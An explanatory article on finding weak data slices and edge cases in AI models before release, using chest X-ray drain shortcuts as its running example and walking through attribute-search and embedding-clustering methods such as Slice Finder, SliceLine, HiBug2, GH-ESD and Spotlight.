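# Finding Weaknesses in AI Models Before Release: Clustering Errors and Crowdsourcing Edge Cases

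## What weak slices and edge cases are, and why average scores hide them

Before releasing an AI model, developers usually run it on test inputs and count how often it answers correctly. This score is an average over all the inputs, so a model can score well and still fail badly on particular kinds of input. Developers can use two families of methods to look for these weaknesses before users run into them. In the first, they group the test inputs automatically and pick out the groups where errors are most frequent. In the second, they ask many people to come up with inputs on which the model fails.

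A well-known example involves chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a drain, to let the air out, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 images. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist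 then reviewed the model's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain, and labelled the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 when there was a drain and 0.77 when there wasn't.

A patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can kill. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model detected cases that doctors had already found.

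*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) later tested a version of the same model, CheXNet, on X-rays from another source. The model's AUC for telling collapsed lungs from uncollapsed ones was 0.801 to 0.875 when only the collapsed lungs had tubes, but it fell to between 0.483 and 0.593, depending on the size of the collapse, when only the uncollapsed lungs had them, because the tubes cancelled out nearly all the signal that the model drew from the lungs.

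Newer models may still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on images paired with text, and five did better when drains were present. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on top of one of the five and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain and were labeled as having none, so it is unclear how much the smaller gap means.

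### The arithmetic of a small slice

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 items and it gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 errors. Suppose 200 of the items share some feature, and the model gets only 40% of those right. Those 200 items are 2% of the data but contain 120 errors, or 24% of the total. Fixing all 120 would leave 380 errors and raise the average by only 1.2 points, to 96.2%, even though the model had been failing on most of the group.

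Average scores hide weak groups because they weight each group by its size. If a group makes up a share *w* of the data and the model's accuracy on it is *a*, the model's errors on that group lower the overall score by *w* × (1 − *a*). In this example, that is 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012. Even if the model gets every case in the group wrong, the overall score falls by only *w*.

The average can rise even as the weak group gets worse. If an update makes the model get all 200 items in the group wrong, 80 more errors than before, but adds 100 correct answers elsewhere, overall accuracy rises to 95.2%. A developer who watches only that number would ship the update. Changes in smaller groups are hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 items, a 95% score has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the random selection of test items, while fixing every error in a 20-item group with the same 40%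 accuracy would raise the score by only 0.12 points.

Sometimes breaking the average up by category is enough to expose a weak slice. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, put 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five small open models that answer in text. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs. Their overall accuracy was barely above chance, so the average did give some warning. The average was more misleading for MedGemma-4B, which had the best of the five, 69.8%, but found only 38% of the collapsed lungs. Scoring each diagnosis separately reveals these failures because the data set labels the diagnoses. ChestX-ray14 doesn't label chest drains, so finding weaknesses involving drains requires a search.

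### Slices, edge cases and unknown unknowns

A slice is a set of inputs that share a characteristic, such as photographs taken at night. "Subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" mean much the same, as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out. An error slice is a slice on which the target model, the one the developer is checking for weaknesses, does markedly worse than on the data as a whole.

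"Markedly" needs a number. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use this test, with a threshold τ that the developer chooses:

accuracy on all the data − accuracy on the slice > τ

At τ = 0.2, the 200 items above qualify because the gap is 0.55. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the slice with everything outside it, and its experiments use a threshold of 10 points. The two comparisons give nearly the same gap for a small slice (55 points against the whole and 56 against the rest in this example). But if a slice makes up half the data, its gap against the whole is only half its gap against the rest, because the slice also lowers the overall figure. No theory fixes τ, and the right value depends on the application, since a five-point gap may be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photos but unacceptable in a hospital.

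High error alone doesn't make a group useful. The 500 errors in the example form a group with 0% accuracy, simply because every item in it is an error. A useful group must also have coherence, which Johnson and colleagues define as being "united by a single human-understandable concept". *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples pushed the model towards them. A group can meet one definition but not the other. "Photographs taken at night" is a clear concept, but the errors under it might stem partly from blur and partly from bad labels. Errors with a single cause may also have nothing in common that a person can see. Most work on the subject uses the first definition, probably because developers need to be able to describe a weakness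 before they can do much about it.

An edge case is an unusual but possible input that the ordinary evaluation data covers thinly or not at all. The definition concerns only the data, so a model may handle an edge case correctly. For example, Pedersen and colleagues found a picture of a skull labelled with lung diseases in PadChest, a large collection of chest X-rays. A model in daily hospital use will presumably receive a misfiled skull image eventually, and a score computed on chest images doesn't show how the model will respond.

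The third term, "unknown unknowns", concerns the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) separates known unknowns, where the model is unsure, from unknown unknowns, where it is confident and wrong. The term "unknown unknowns" also implies that the developers did not anticipate such inputs. Known unknowns are easy to find because a person can sort the inputs by confidence and check those at the bottom of the list. Unknown unknowns are at the top, mixed in with correct answers. On Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax questions, half of which had the answer "yes", Qwen2.5-VL-7B was on average 97.6% confident but right exactly half the time. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) attributes such errors mainly to a mismatch between the training data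 and the cases the model meets later. Because these errors can't be detected from the model's own confidence, the correction has to come from outside the model, usually from a person who knows the right answer.

### Where error slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and found that rarity, misleading correlations and noisy labels were the common causes.

The simplest cause of a weak slice is rarity, which leaves the model few examples to learn from. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked at a model that detects hip fractures with an overall sensitivity (the share of real fractures it catches) of 98.1%. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures, which made up 81 of the 643 fractures in the test.

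The drains are an example of a misleading correlation. A feature in the training data usually accompanies the right answer, so the model learns the feature and fails when the two don't occur together. Here, the model misses collapsed lungs without drains and raises false alarms for uncollapsed lungs with drains.

Noisy labels do harm when they are concentrated in one kind of input. In MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". A model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on that disease. But if the test labels for a slice like this have the same fault as the training labels, some of the model's "errors" are correct answers marked wrong.

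These causes can overlap. Degenerative disease, for example, is also hard to see, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count as a separate cause. But the right fix depends on the cause. Collecting more examples helps when a condition is rare, but more X-rays from the same hospital would mostly add more patients with drains, and extra data doesn't fix labels that annotators keep getting wrong.

### Held-out data, embeddings and clustering

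Held-out data are labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers use held-out data to compute the average score and to search for error slices. They usually get this data by splitting one collection in two. Any peculiarity of the collection then ends up in both halves, which is how a model that had learned to spot drains could pass its test.

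To group similar inputs automatically, an algorithm needs a way to measure similarity. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because two photographs of snow may have almost no pixel values in common. An algorithm can compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the closer two points are, the more similar the inputs. Neural networks produce embeddings as a by-product, in the layers just before the output. A developer can take them from the target model or from a separate one such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place images close to text that describes them.

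The choice of embedding determines which examples count as similar, and therefore which slices can be found. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training makes a model insensitive to features such as sensor noise, so its own embeddings may lack the feature that causes the errors. They instead grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. The model's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much.

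The simplest way to cluster the points is k-means. The user picks a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the embeddings of the pneumothorax cases and found two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one, so a person looking through both would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The same procedure did not separate any useful groups in MURA. The researchers also already knew what they hoped to find, so even the pneumothorax result was an easier test than a real search.

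A Gaussian mixture replaces the centres used in k-means with bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a centre, a spread and a weight, which the algorithm adjusts to fit the points as well as possible. Clouds can differ in size and stretch more in some directions than others, and each point has a probability of belonging to each cloud. For example, if two clouds of equal weight are centred at 0 and 4 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, a point at 1.5 belongs to the left cloud with probability 0.88 and to the right one with probability 0.12. K-means would assign the point entirely to the left cluster.

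Both procedures, as described, group similar inputs without using the model's errors, and the developer checks afterwards whether any group has a high error rate. Error-aware clustering also uses the errors, so it groups inputs that are alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a related method, a Gaussian mixture over embeddings and the model's predictions, to chest X-rays. It found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Splitting the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 images with 5% accuracy. Of these, 721 showed harmless lesions, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Part of such a gap comes from the method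 itself, because grouping images by the model's predictions tends to put false alarms together. But the skin-lesion groups also matched visible features such as colour and size well, which would not be expected if the images had been grouped by predictions alone.

### What each search can reach

Any clustering algorithm can find only weaknesses that are present in data somebody has already collected and scored. Suppose one input in 10,000 in real use is of some troublesome kind. A test set of 10,000 items has a 37% chance of containing no such inputs. On average it will contain one, and even one or two would be too few to form a cluster.

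People can suggest inputs that the data lacks. Someone who has driven in snow can think of a snow-covered stop sign even if the test set has none. According to an article from the NYU Center for Data Science, humans are much better than machines at finding gaps in a dataset. That is plausible for gaps a person can imagine, but less so for something like the faint pattern a particular scanner leaves in its images. Nobody would think to propose that pattern, but a clustering algorithm can detect it if the embedding records it. Crowdsourcing and clustering therefore miss different weaknesses, and a developer who uses only one should expect to miss some.

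The two approaches developed separately. In 2011, *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) challenged paid workers to find a model's unknown unknowns, and Aroyo and Paritosh's CATS4ML challenge applied the idea to an existing collection of images a decade later. On the automated side, the 2019 chest-drain study named the problem "hidden stratification", and clustering methods such as Spotlight and Domino followed in 2022. More recent work uses language and concepts that people can name. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible weaknesses and then tests them against the data, while *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters errors by the concepts that the target model got wrong in producing its answer.

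### The order of work

The work after the search is much the same whichever way the search is done. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company with a model that detects objects in photographs from a car's dashboard. The company runs a clustering algorithm to find groups of photographs with many errors. A person looks through one group and says that the model misses stop signs in snow. This statement is a slice hypothesis, a claim in words about where the model does worse, and so far it is only a guess from a handful of pictures. To check it, the company gathers a validation sample of photographs of stop signs in snow that were not used in the search, and measures the model's accuracy on them.

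If the company skips that step and the model in fact does just as well in snow, the company will have sent its cars to the mountains for nothing. Retraining on the new pictures may also make the model worse somewhere else. *GH-ESD* reverses the first two steps, starting with descriptions and then finding matching images, but it also tests each description before keeping it.

The next step is to repair the model. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes how developers expanded a model's training data with manually annotated X-rays of patients lying down, which helped reduce how often the model mistook chest drains for collapsed lungs. When retraining is too slow or does not work, a company can keep the model out of places where it fails, for instance by delaying the launch in snowy regions. The last step is to report the weakness to whoever decides where the model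 is used, because they can't act on it unless they know about it. As Stanford AI Lab notes, a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients probably should not go to a children's hospital.

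## Searching named attributes for groups with high error

The simplest search works on data that has named attributes, such as a table with a row for each person and columns for age, sex and occupation. A program can split the rows by each column, compute the error rate for every value and list the values with the highest rates. It also has to try combinations, because a model may work in rain and in darkness but fail on rainy nights. Each combination is a slice, and the developer can see what it contains by reading its definition ("weather = rain and time = night").

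The difficulty is the number of combinations. If there are *n* attributes with *m* values each, the number of slices that use exactly *i* of the attributes is C(*n*, *i*) × *m*^*i*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attributes. For 10,000 photographs with ten attributes of five values each, this gives:

| Attributes combined | Number of slices | Average photographs per slice |
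|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 400 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 80 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 16 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3.2 |

There are about 60 million combinations of all lengths, or 6,000 times the number of photographs. Most match no photographs, and many of the rest match so few that one or two chance errors give them a high error rate. A search therefore needs a way to skip most combinations and to avoid reporting those whose error rates are high only by chance.

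### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a program that starts with the broadest slices. It cuts numerical columns into ranges and tests every slice with a single attribute before testing pairs and triples of attributes. The slices form a lattice, a network in which each slice leads to narrower ones with one more condition. For example, "rain" and "night" both lead to "rain and night".

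Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data in two ways. The effect size measures how big the gap is:

effect size = √2 × (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

Here *L*₁ is the average loss on the slice, *L*₂ is the average loss on everything else, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the losses. Loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An effect size of 1 means that the averages are about one standard deviation apart. The program also runs Welch's t-test, which divides the gap by its standard error to check whether chance could explain it:

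*t* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items in the slice and outside it. Take the earlier example of 10,000 items with 500 errors, 120 of which fall in a slice of 200. The effect size is 1.5 and *t* is about 16, so the gap is large and almost certainly real. A slice of 20 items with two errors has double the average error rate, but its effect size is 0.19 and its *t* is 0.75, which chance produces easily.

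If a slice passes both tests, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't divide it further. It adds another condition to the slices that fail, and it stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for. This keeps the list short and the slices broad, but it can miss the slice where the model does worst. If a model does fairly badly at night and terribly on rainy nights, the program may report "night" and never test "night and rain".

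Testing many slices also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, eight independent tests on harmless slices have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Slice Finder limits this with α-investing, which gives the search an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each discovery restores some, so the user doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance.

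Chung and colleagues tried the program on census records of 30,000 people, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The top five slices were people living with a spouse (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and people with capital gains of exactly $3,103 (94) or $4,386 (67). These descriptions are easy to understand, but the first three slices overlap heavily and together cover almost half the data. Married people's incomes may also just be harder to predict from the available columns, in which case the slice doesn't point to anything a developer could fix.

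In the same experiments, k-means clustering, which doesn't use the model's errors, produced clusters with average effect sizes around zero. Chung and colleagues also planted artificial weaknesses by picking random slices and flipping half of their labels. The lattice search recovered these slices most accurately, followed by a decision tree and then k-means. But the researchers had defined the slices by attributes, which favours a method that searches attributes.

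### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's stopping rules can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their own program replaces the two tests with a single score and guarantees to find the slices that score highest. The score is

score = *a* × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − *a*) × (*n* / slice size − 1)

where "slice error" is the error rate on the slice, *n* is the number of items in the data, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The full data set always scores 0.

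Suppose *a* is 0.95, the data has 10,000 items and the average error rate is 5%. The 200-item slice with 60% error has 12 times the average error rate and is one-fiftieth of the data, so it scores 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 49 = 8.0. A 20-item slice in which every answer is wrong scores 0.95 × 19 − 0.05 × 499 = −6.9. SliceLine returns only slices with positive scores, so it would discard the 20-item slice.

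A little algebra shows where the line falls. Let *f* be the share of all the errors that are in the slice. The ratio of slice error to average error equals *f* × *n* / slice size, so the score becomes

score = (*n* / slice size) × (*a* × *f* − (1 − *a*)) − (2*a* − 1)

When *a* is above 0.5, the score can be positive only if *f* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*. At *a* = 0.95, a slice needs more than 5.3% of all the errors, and the 20-item slice has only 4%. At *a* = 0.99, the threshold drops to about 1%, and the same slice scores 13.8. At *a* = 0.5 or below, no slice can have a positive score, because it would need more than all of the errors. Sagadeeva and Boehm use 0.95 in most of their experiments, but their listing of the algorithm gives 0.5 as the default, so a developer who copies that value will get no slices back.

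SliceLine also has a minimum slice size, by default 1% of the data or 32 items, whichever is larger. That would exclude the 20-item slice at any weight. A developer worried about rare but dangerous failures has to change both settings.

The program saves time by ruling out whole branches of the lattice. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove items, so a narrower slice never has more items or more errors than the broader ones it came from. If only 90 photographs show fog, every combination that includes fog is below the 100-item minimum, and the program can skip them all. If 1,000 photographs were taken indoors but contain only 20 of the 500 errors (4%), no combination that includes "indoors" can reach the 5.3% bar, so the program can skip those too. SliceLine calculates its limits from counts because the error rate can rise or fall as conditions are added. It also drops a branch when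 the best possible score there is no higher than the scores it has already found.

On nearly the same census data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search combinations of up to three attributes, and at most 68 seconds with no limit on the number of attributes. Slice Finder had taken over 100 seconds on one processor. SliceLine also searched 192 million advertising records for combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Only 209 of the 76 million attribute values in those records were common enough to keep. The pruning works less well when columns are strongly correlated, because combinations of many attributes then still match many items, so Sagadeeva and Boehm had to cap the number of attributes for several data sets. An open-source version, sliceline, allows at most four attributes by default but accepts slices as small as ten items.

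SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the minimum slice size is large and a person inspects the results. They are right at the example's settings, where a 100-item slice needs at least 32 errors for a positive score and would have about five by chance. The argument is weaker for slices of ten items. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses both a minimum size and a significance test, and explores the candidates with the strongest statistical evidence first.

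### Attributes written by models

Photographs and text seldom come with useful attributes attached. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 popular text projects on a site for sharing model evaluations and found that developers mostly grouped data by properties a short program can compute, such as text length. Language and vision models can now supply richer attributes. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) had ChatGPT suggest attributes that might matter for a task, then used a model that handles both images and text to tag each picture with them. For faces, the attributes might include age and hair colour. The search can then proceed as it would on a table.

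Yang and colleagues' program, SemSlicer, tags text. A developer types a criterion such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 can label a few examples, and a smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every text in the data. This finds texts that a keyword search would miss. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and a longer list of phrases found only 65%.

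Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members were already labelled. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of returned texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice that the program returned. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and human editing raised the average to 75.9%. The automatic version scored only 30% on online comments that mention men, partly because some of the reference labels were wrong. The researchers reviewed 40 texts from this slice and three others with similar problems, all of which were counted as wrongly included under the reference labels, and agreed with SemSlicer on 24.

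Even with these errors, SemSlicer identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Tagging 6,000 comments for one criterion cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. But a person still has to supply the criterion, so SemSlicer can only check for weaknesses that someone already suspects.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automates the whole process for images. Earlier tools mostly described the main object, so HiBug2 also asks GPT for attributes of the background and of the image as a whole, such as clutter and sharpness. To find attributes specific to the data, it shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ. It then fixes a list of allowed tags for each attribute, tags every image, and searches the combinations of tags, dropping any with fewer than ten images. For combinations of four attributes,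 this search was about 510 times faster than trying every combination.

A slice counted as an error slice if performance on it was at least 0.2 below the overall figure. On pictures of five kinds of bear, the program found 1,086 such slices for ResNet18, an older image classifier. One of them contained white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the classifier confused with polar bears. The program found 11,357 error slices for a small model that locates people's joints. That is too many for anyone to read through, and many of them must overlap heavily.

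Developers can still use the list to guide repairs without reading it. Chen and colleagues retrained the bear classifier with about 500 extra images chosen from its worst slices, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. The same number of random images raised it to 81.7%, and images chosen with the original HiBug raised it to 83.2%. Choosing images by slice helped, but most of the improvement came from having more data.

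### GH-ESD and relations between objects

Tags work poorly when a failure depends on how objects relate to each other. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" are easy tags to apply, but they don't record whether a person, a car or a tree is hiding the bicycle. Scoring a whole photograph is also a problem for models that detect objects, because the score may combine ten objects that the model found with one that it missed.

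GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, applies written hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to individual objects. A language model generates some hypotheses from the task description alone and others from captions of image regions. A vision-language model then checks whether each hypothesis fits a given region, and the relative probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a matching score between 0 and 1.

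The program then checks whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. If being hidden by a person causes the detector to miss bicycles, the clearest examples should have the most misses. GH-ESD sorts the regions with scores above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in a window that slides along the ranking, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. The steepest of many short windows could be steep by luck, but Zhang and colleagues got almost the same accuracy using a rank correlation with a significance test, so luck probably wasn't a big factor in their results. The slope check could miss a slice where the model fails equally often on clear and doubtful examples, because there would be no slope even if the error rate were high.

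To test the method, three researchers defined 42 error slices in over 12,000 images, half for object detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, meaning that on average 73% of the ten top-ranked members of a returned slice belonged to the true slice. HiBug2 scored 0.63 and HiBug 0.31. For the top five members, GH-ESD scored 0.78 and HiBug2, running on the same language model, scored 0.77. This test was probably easier than a real search, because the researchers replaced the models' output outside the defined slices with correct answers, which removed all the scattered errors.

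GH-ESD also returned far fewer results than HiBug2. Of its 102 hypotheses, 74% were related to a true slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged which results counted as related, so the comparison may somewhat favor GH-ESD. Hypotheses written from the task description alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, those drawn from the images reached 0.21, and the two together reached 0.73. Most of the benefit therefore came from weaknesses that a language model could guess before it saw any of the data.

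### FailureAtlas and image generators

A developer testing a model that makes images from text doesn't need a data set to search, because a program can write the inputs. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 758 things to draw and 437 attributes, including colours, materials, actions and weather. They used a language model to remove implausible pairs, but with up to two attributes for each thing, about 7.4 million combinations remained. The researchers wanted 25 images for each combination.

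The program FailureAtlas starts with single things ("dog") and adds attributes one at a time. An image generator draws each request, and another model picks the best description of each image from a list. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the request, the program records the request as an error slice and skips every more detailed version of it. The assumption is that a generator that can't draw a dog can't draw a jumping dog either. This is occasionally wrong, since "a red strawberry" can be easier to draw than "a strawberry". During the search, FailureAtlas also trains a small model to predict which combinations will fail, and trying those first roughly doubled how fast it found failures.

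For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, the program tested 439,467 combinations with about 11 million images and found 247,430 error slices. It found 439,942 for the newer SDXL Turbo. The better model has more error slices because it failed less often on simple requests, so the program went on to test more of the complicated ones. Comparing the models on single things is fairer because the program tested both on all 758. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 and SDXL Turbo on 91.

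Some of these slices are probably mistakes by the judging model. Its answers agreed with people's on 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes. If a generator always drew an attribute correctly and the judge wrongly rejected 15% of the images at random, the measured success rate over 25 images would fall below 80% about one time in six. If the wrong rejections clustered on particular attributes, they would create whole families of false slices. However, Chen and colleagues do show individual failures that are obvious, such as SDXL Turbo producing a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter.

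### Wrong tags and missing attributes

Wrong tags distort a slice's measured error rate more when the slice is rare, though Chen, Zhao and Xu argue that occasional ones hardly matter because a few misplaced images don't change the average. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs show snow and the model gets 60% of them wrong, as before. The tagger finds all 200 but also tags 2% of the other photographs as snow. This adds 196 photographs without snow, about half of the tagged slice, and lowers the measured error rate to 32%, which is still high enough to notice. If only 20 photographs show snow and the model gets every one wrong, the same tagger produces a slice of about 220 with an error rate of 13%, which is below HiBug2's threshold. Wrong tags can also create a weakness that isn't there, if the tagger and the target model make mistakes on the same blurry pictures.

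A developer can spot tagging errors by looking through a slice, but a missing attribute leaves no such evidence. Even an attribute on the list may not be the one the developer needs. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised only after seeing this slice that they wanted texts about imbalances of power between people. Slices can also be hard to interpret. In Slice Finder's test on credit card fraud, the data's owners had hidden the meaning of most columns, so the program reported slices such as "V14 between −3.69 and −1.00".

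Having a model write the list takes less human work and produces a longer list, but it still includes only attributes that the model generates on its own or detects in a sample of images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically written hypotheses may be incomplete. For chest X-rays, a language model might well suggest drains, but it probably wouldn't suggest the faint pattern left by a scanner, and a vision model might be unable to tag that pattern.

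## Clustering embeddings to find error slices nobody labelled

Clustering doesn't need a list of attributes, so it can group inputs by a shared feature that nobody has named. But it returns only a set of images, and a person or another model has to work out what they have in common.

Most clustering programs embed the inputs, often reduce each embedding to fewer numbers, cluster the inputs in a way that takes the errors into account, and rank the clusters from worst to best.

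Embeddings from the target model's last layers show which inputs it treats alike. Embeddings from a separate model, such as CLIP, may keep details that the target model discards, and they work even if the developer can only send inputs to the target model and read its answers. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeddings from a separate model usually worked better, though their advantage was much smaller when a misleading correlation caused the errors.

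Developers reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions because clusters are hard to find in hundreds of dimensions, where most points are about equally far apart. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most. UMAP and t-SNE are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, and they distort longer distances to do so. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), UMAP and t-SNE produced much clearer clusters than PCA in two-dimensional maps of face photographs. A clear gap on a UMAP or t-SNE map is only a hint that two clusters are separate, because both methods can exaggerate small gaps in the original data.

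Error-aware clustering directs the search towards failures, but it also makes the model look worse on each kind of input than it really is, because the program picks out failures and may leave out similar inputs that the model handled correctly.

### Why a weak group stands apart

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give a reason to expect clusters in the target model's own features. A classifier computes its answer from the features in its last layer, so two images with identical features get the same answer. The model detects collapsed lungs with and without chest drains at different rates, so the two groups must have different distributions of features, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more the distributions must differ.

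This guarantee doesn't apply to a separate model like CLIP, which could place both kinds of X-ray in the same region. Even in the target model's features, the weak group may be scattered among the other X-rays instead of forming a cluster, and lie only slightly closer, on average, to the boundary between the two answers.

GEORGE, the program that Sohoni and colleagues built on this idea, reduces the last-layer features with UMAP and clusters each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which for a single point is

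silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Suppose five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, form the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9}. For the point at 8, *a* is 1 and *b* is 7, so its silhouette is 0.86. The average over all points ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means tighter, better separated clusters.

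Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the groups a model does poorly on are often small. GEORGE therefore also splits the data into more clusters than the number with the best silhouette score, and keeps the extra small clusters that hold together well.

GEORGE is mainly meant to repair the weaknesses it finds, by training a new model to minimise the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. On four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subgroup by an average of 22%, while the same training with the true subgroups labelled cut it by 51%. The clusters therefore matched the true subgroups well enough to help, but far from perfectly.

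### Searching for one bad region

GEORGE divides up all the data, including the parts that the model handles well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search for one region with a high loss. Their program, Spotlight, gives each input a weight that depends on its distance from a centre μ:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

An input at the centre has a weight of 1. The number τ, called the precision, sets how quickly the weight falls, and it reaches zero at a distance of 1/√τ. The program adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, on the condition that the weights add up to at least a minimum size *S*:

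maximise Σ(weight × loss) / Σ(weight), subject to Σ(weight) ≥ *S*

If the model's losses on the same five points, at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 1.8, its average loss is 0.84. A spotlight centred at 8.5 with a precision of 1 gives the points at 8 and 9 a weight of 0.75 each and the others zero. The total weight is 1.5, and the weighted average loss is 1.9.

Without a minimum size, the program could raise the weighted loss further, to 2.0, by shrinking the spotlight to the single point at 8. The developer would then learn only which input had the highest loss. If *S* is 3, the spotlight has to widen, and with the centre still at 8.5, the precision must fall to about 0.012. The points at 8 and 9 then have weights close to 1, the points at 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.16, and the weighted loss drops to 1.31. A minimum size larger than the weak group therefore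 mixes in inputs that the model handles well.

d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights contained too few inputs to show a pattern, and the largest contained too much variety. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. At 2%, a spotlight on 10,000 images has a total weight of at least 200, so a weak group of 20 images can supply at most a tenth of it.

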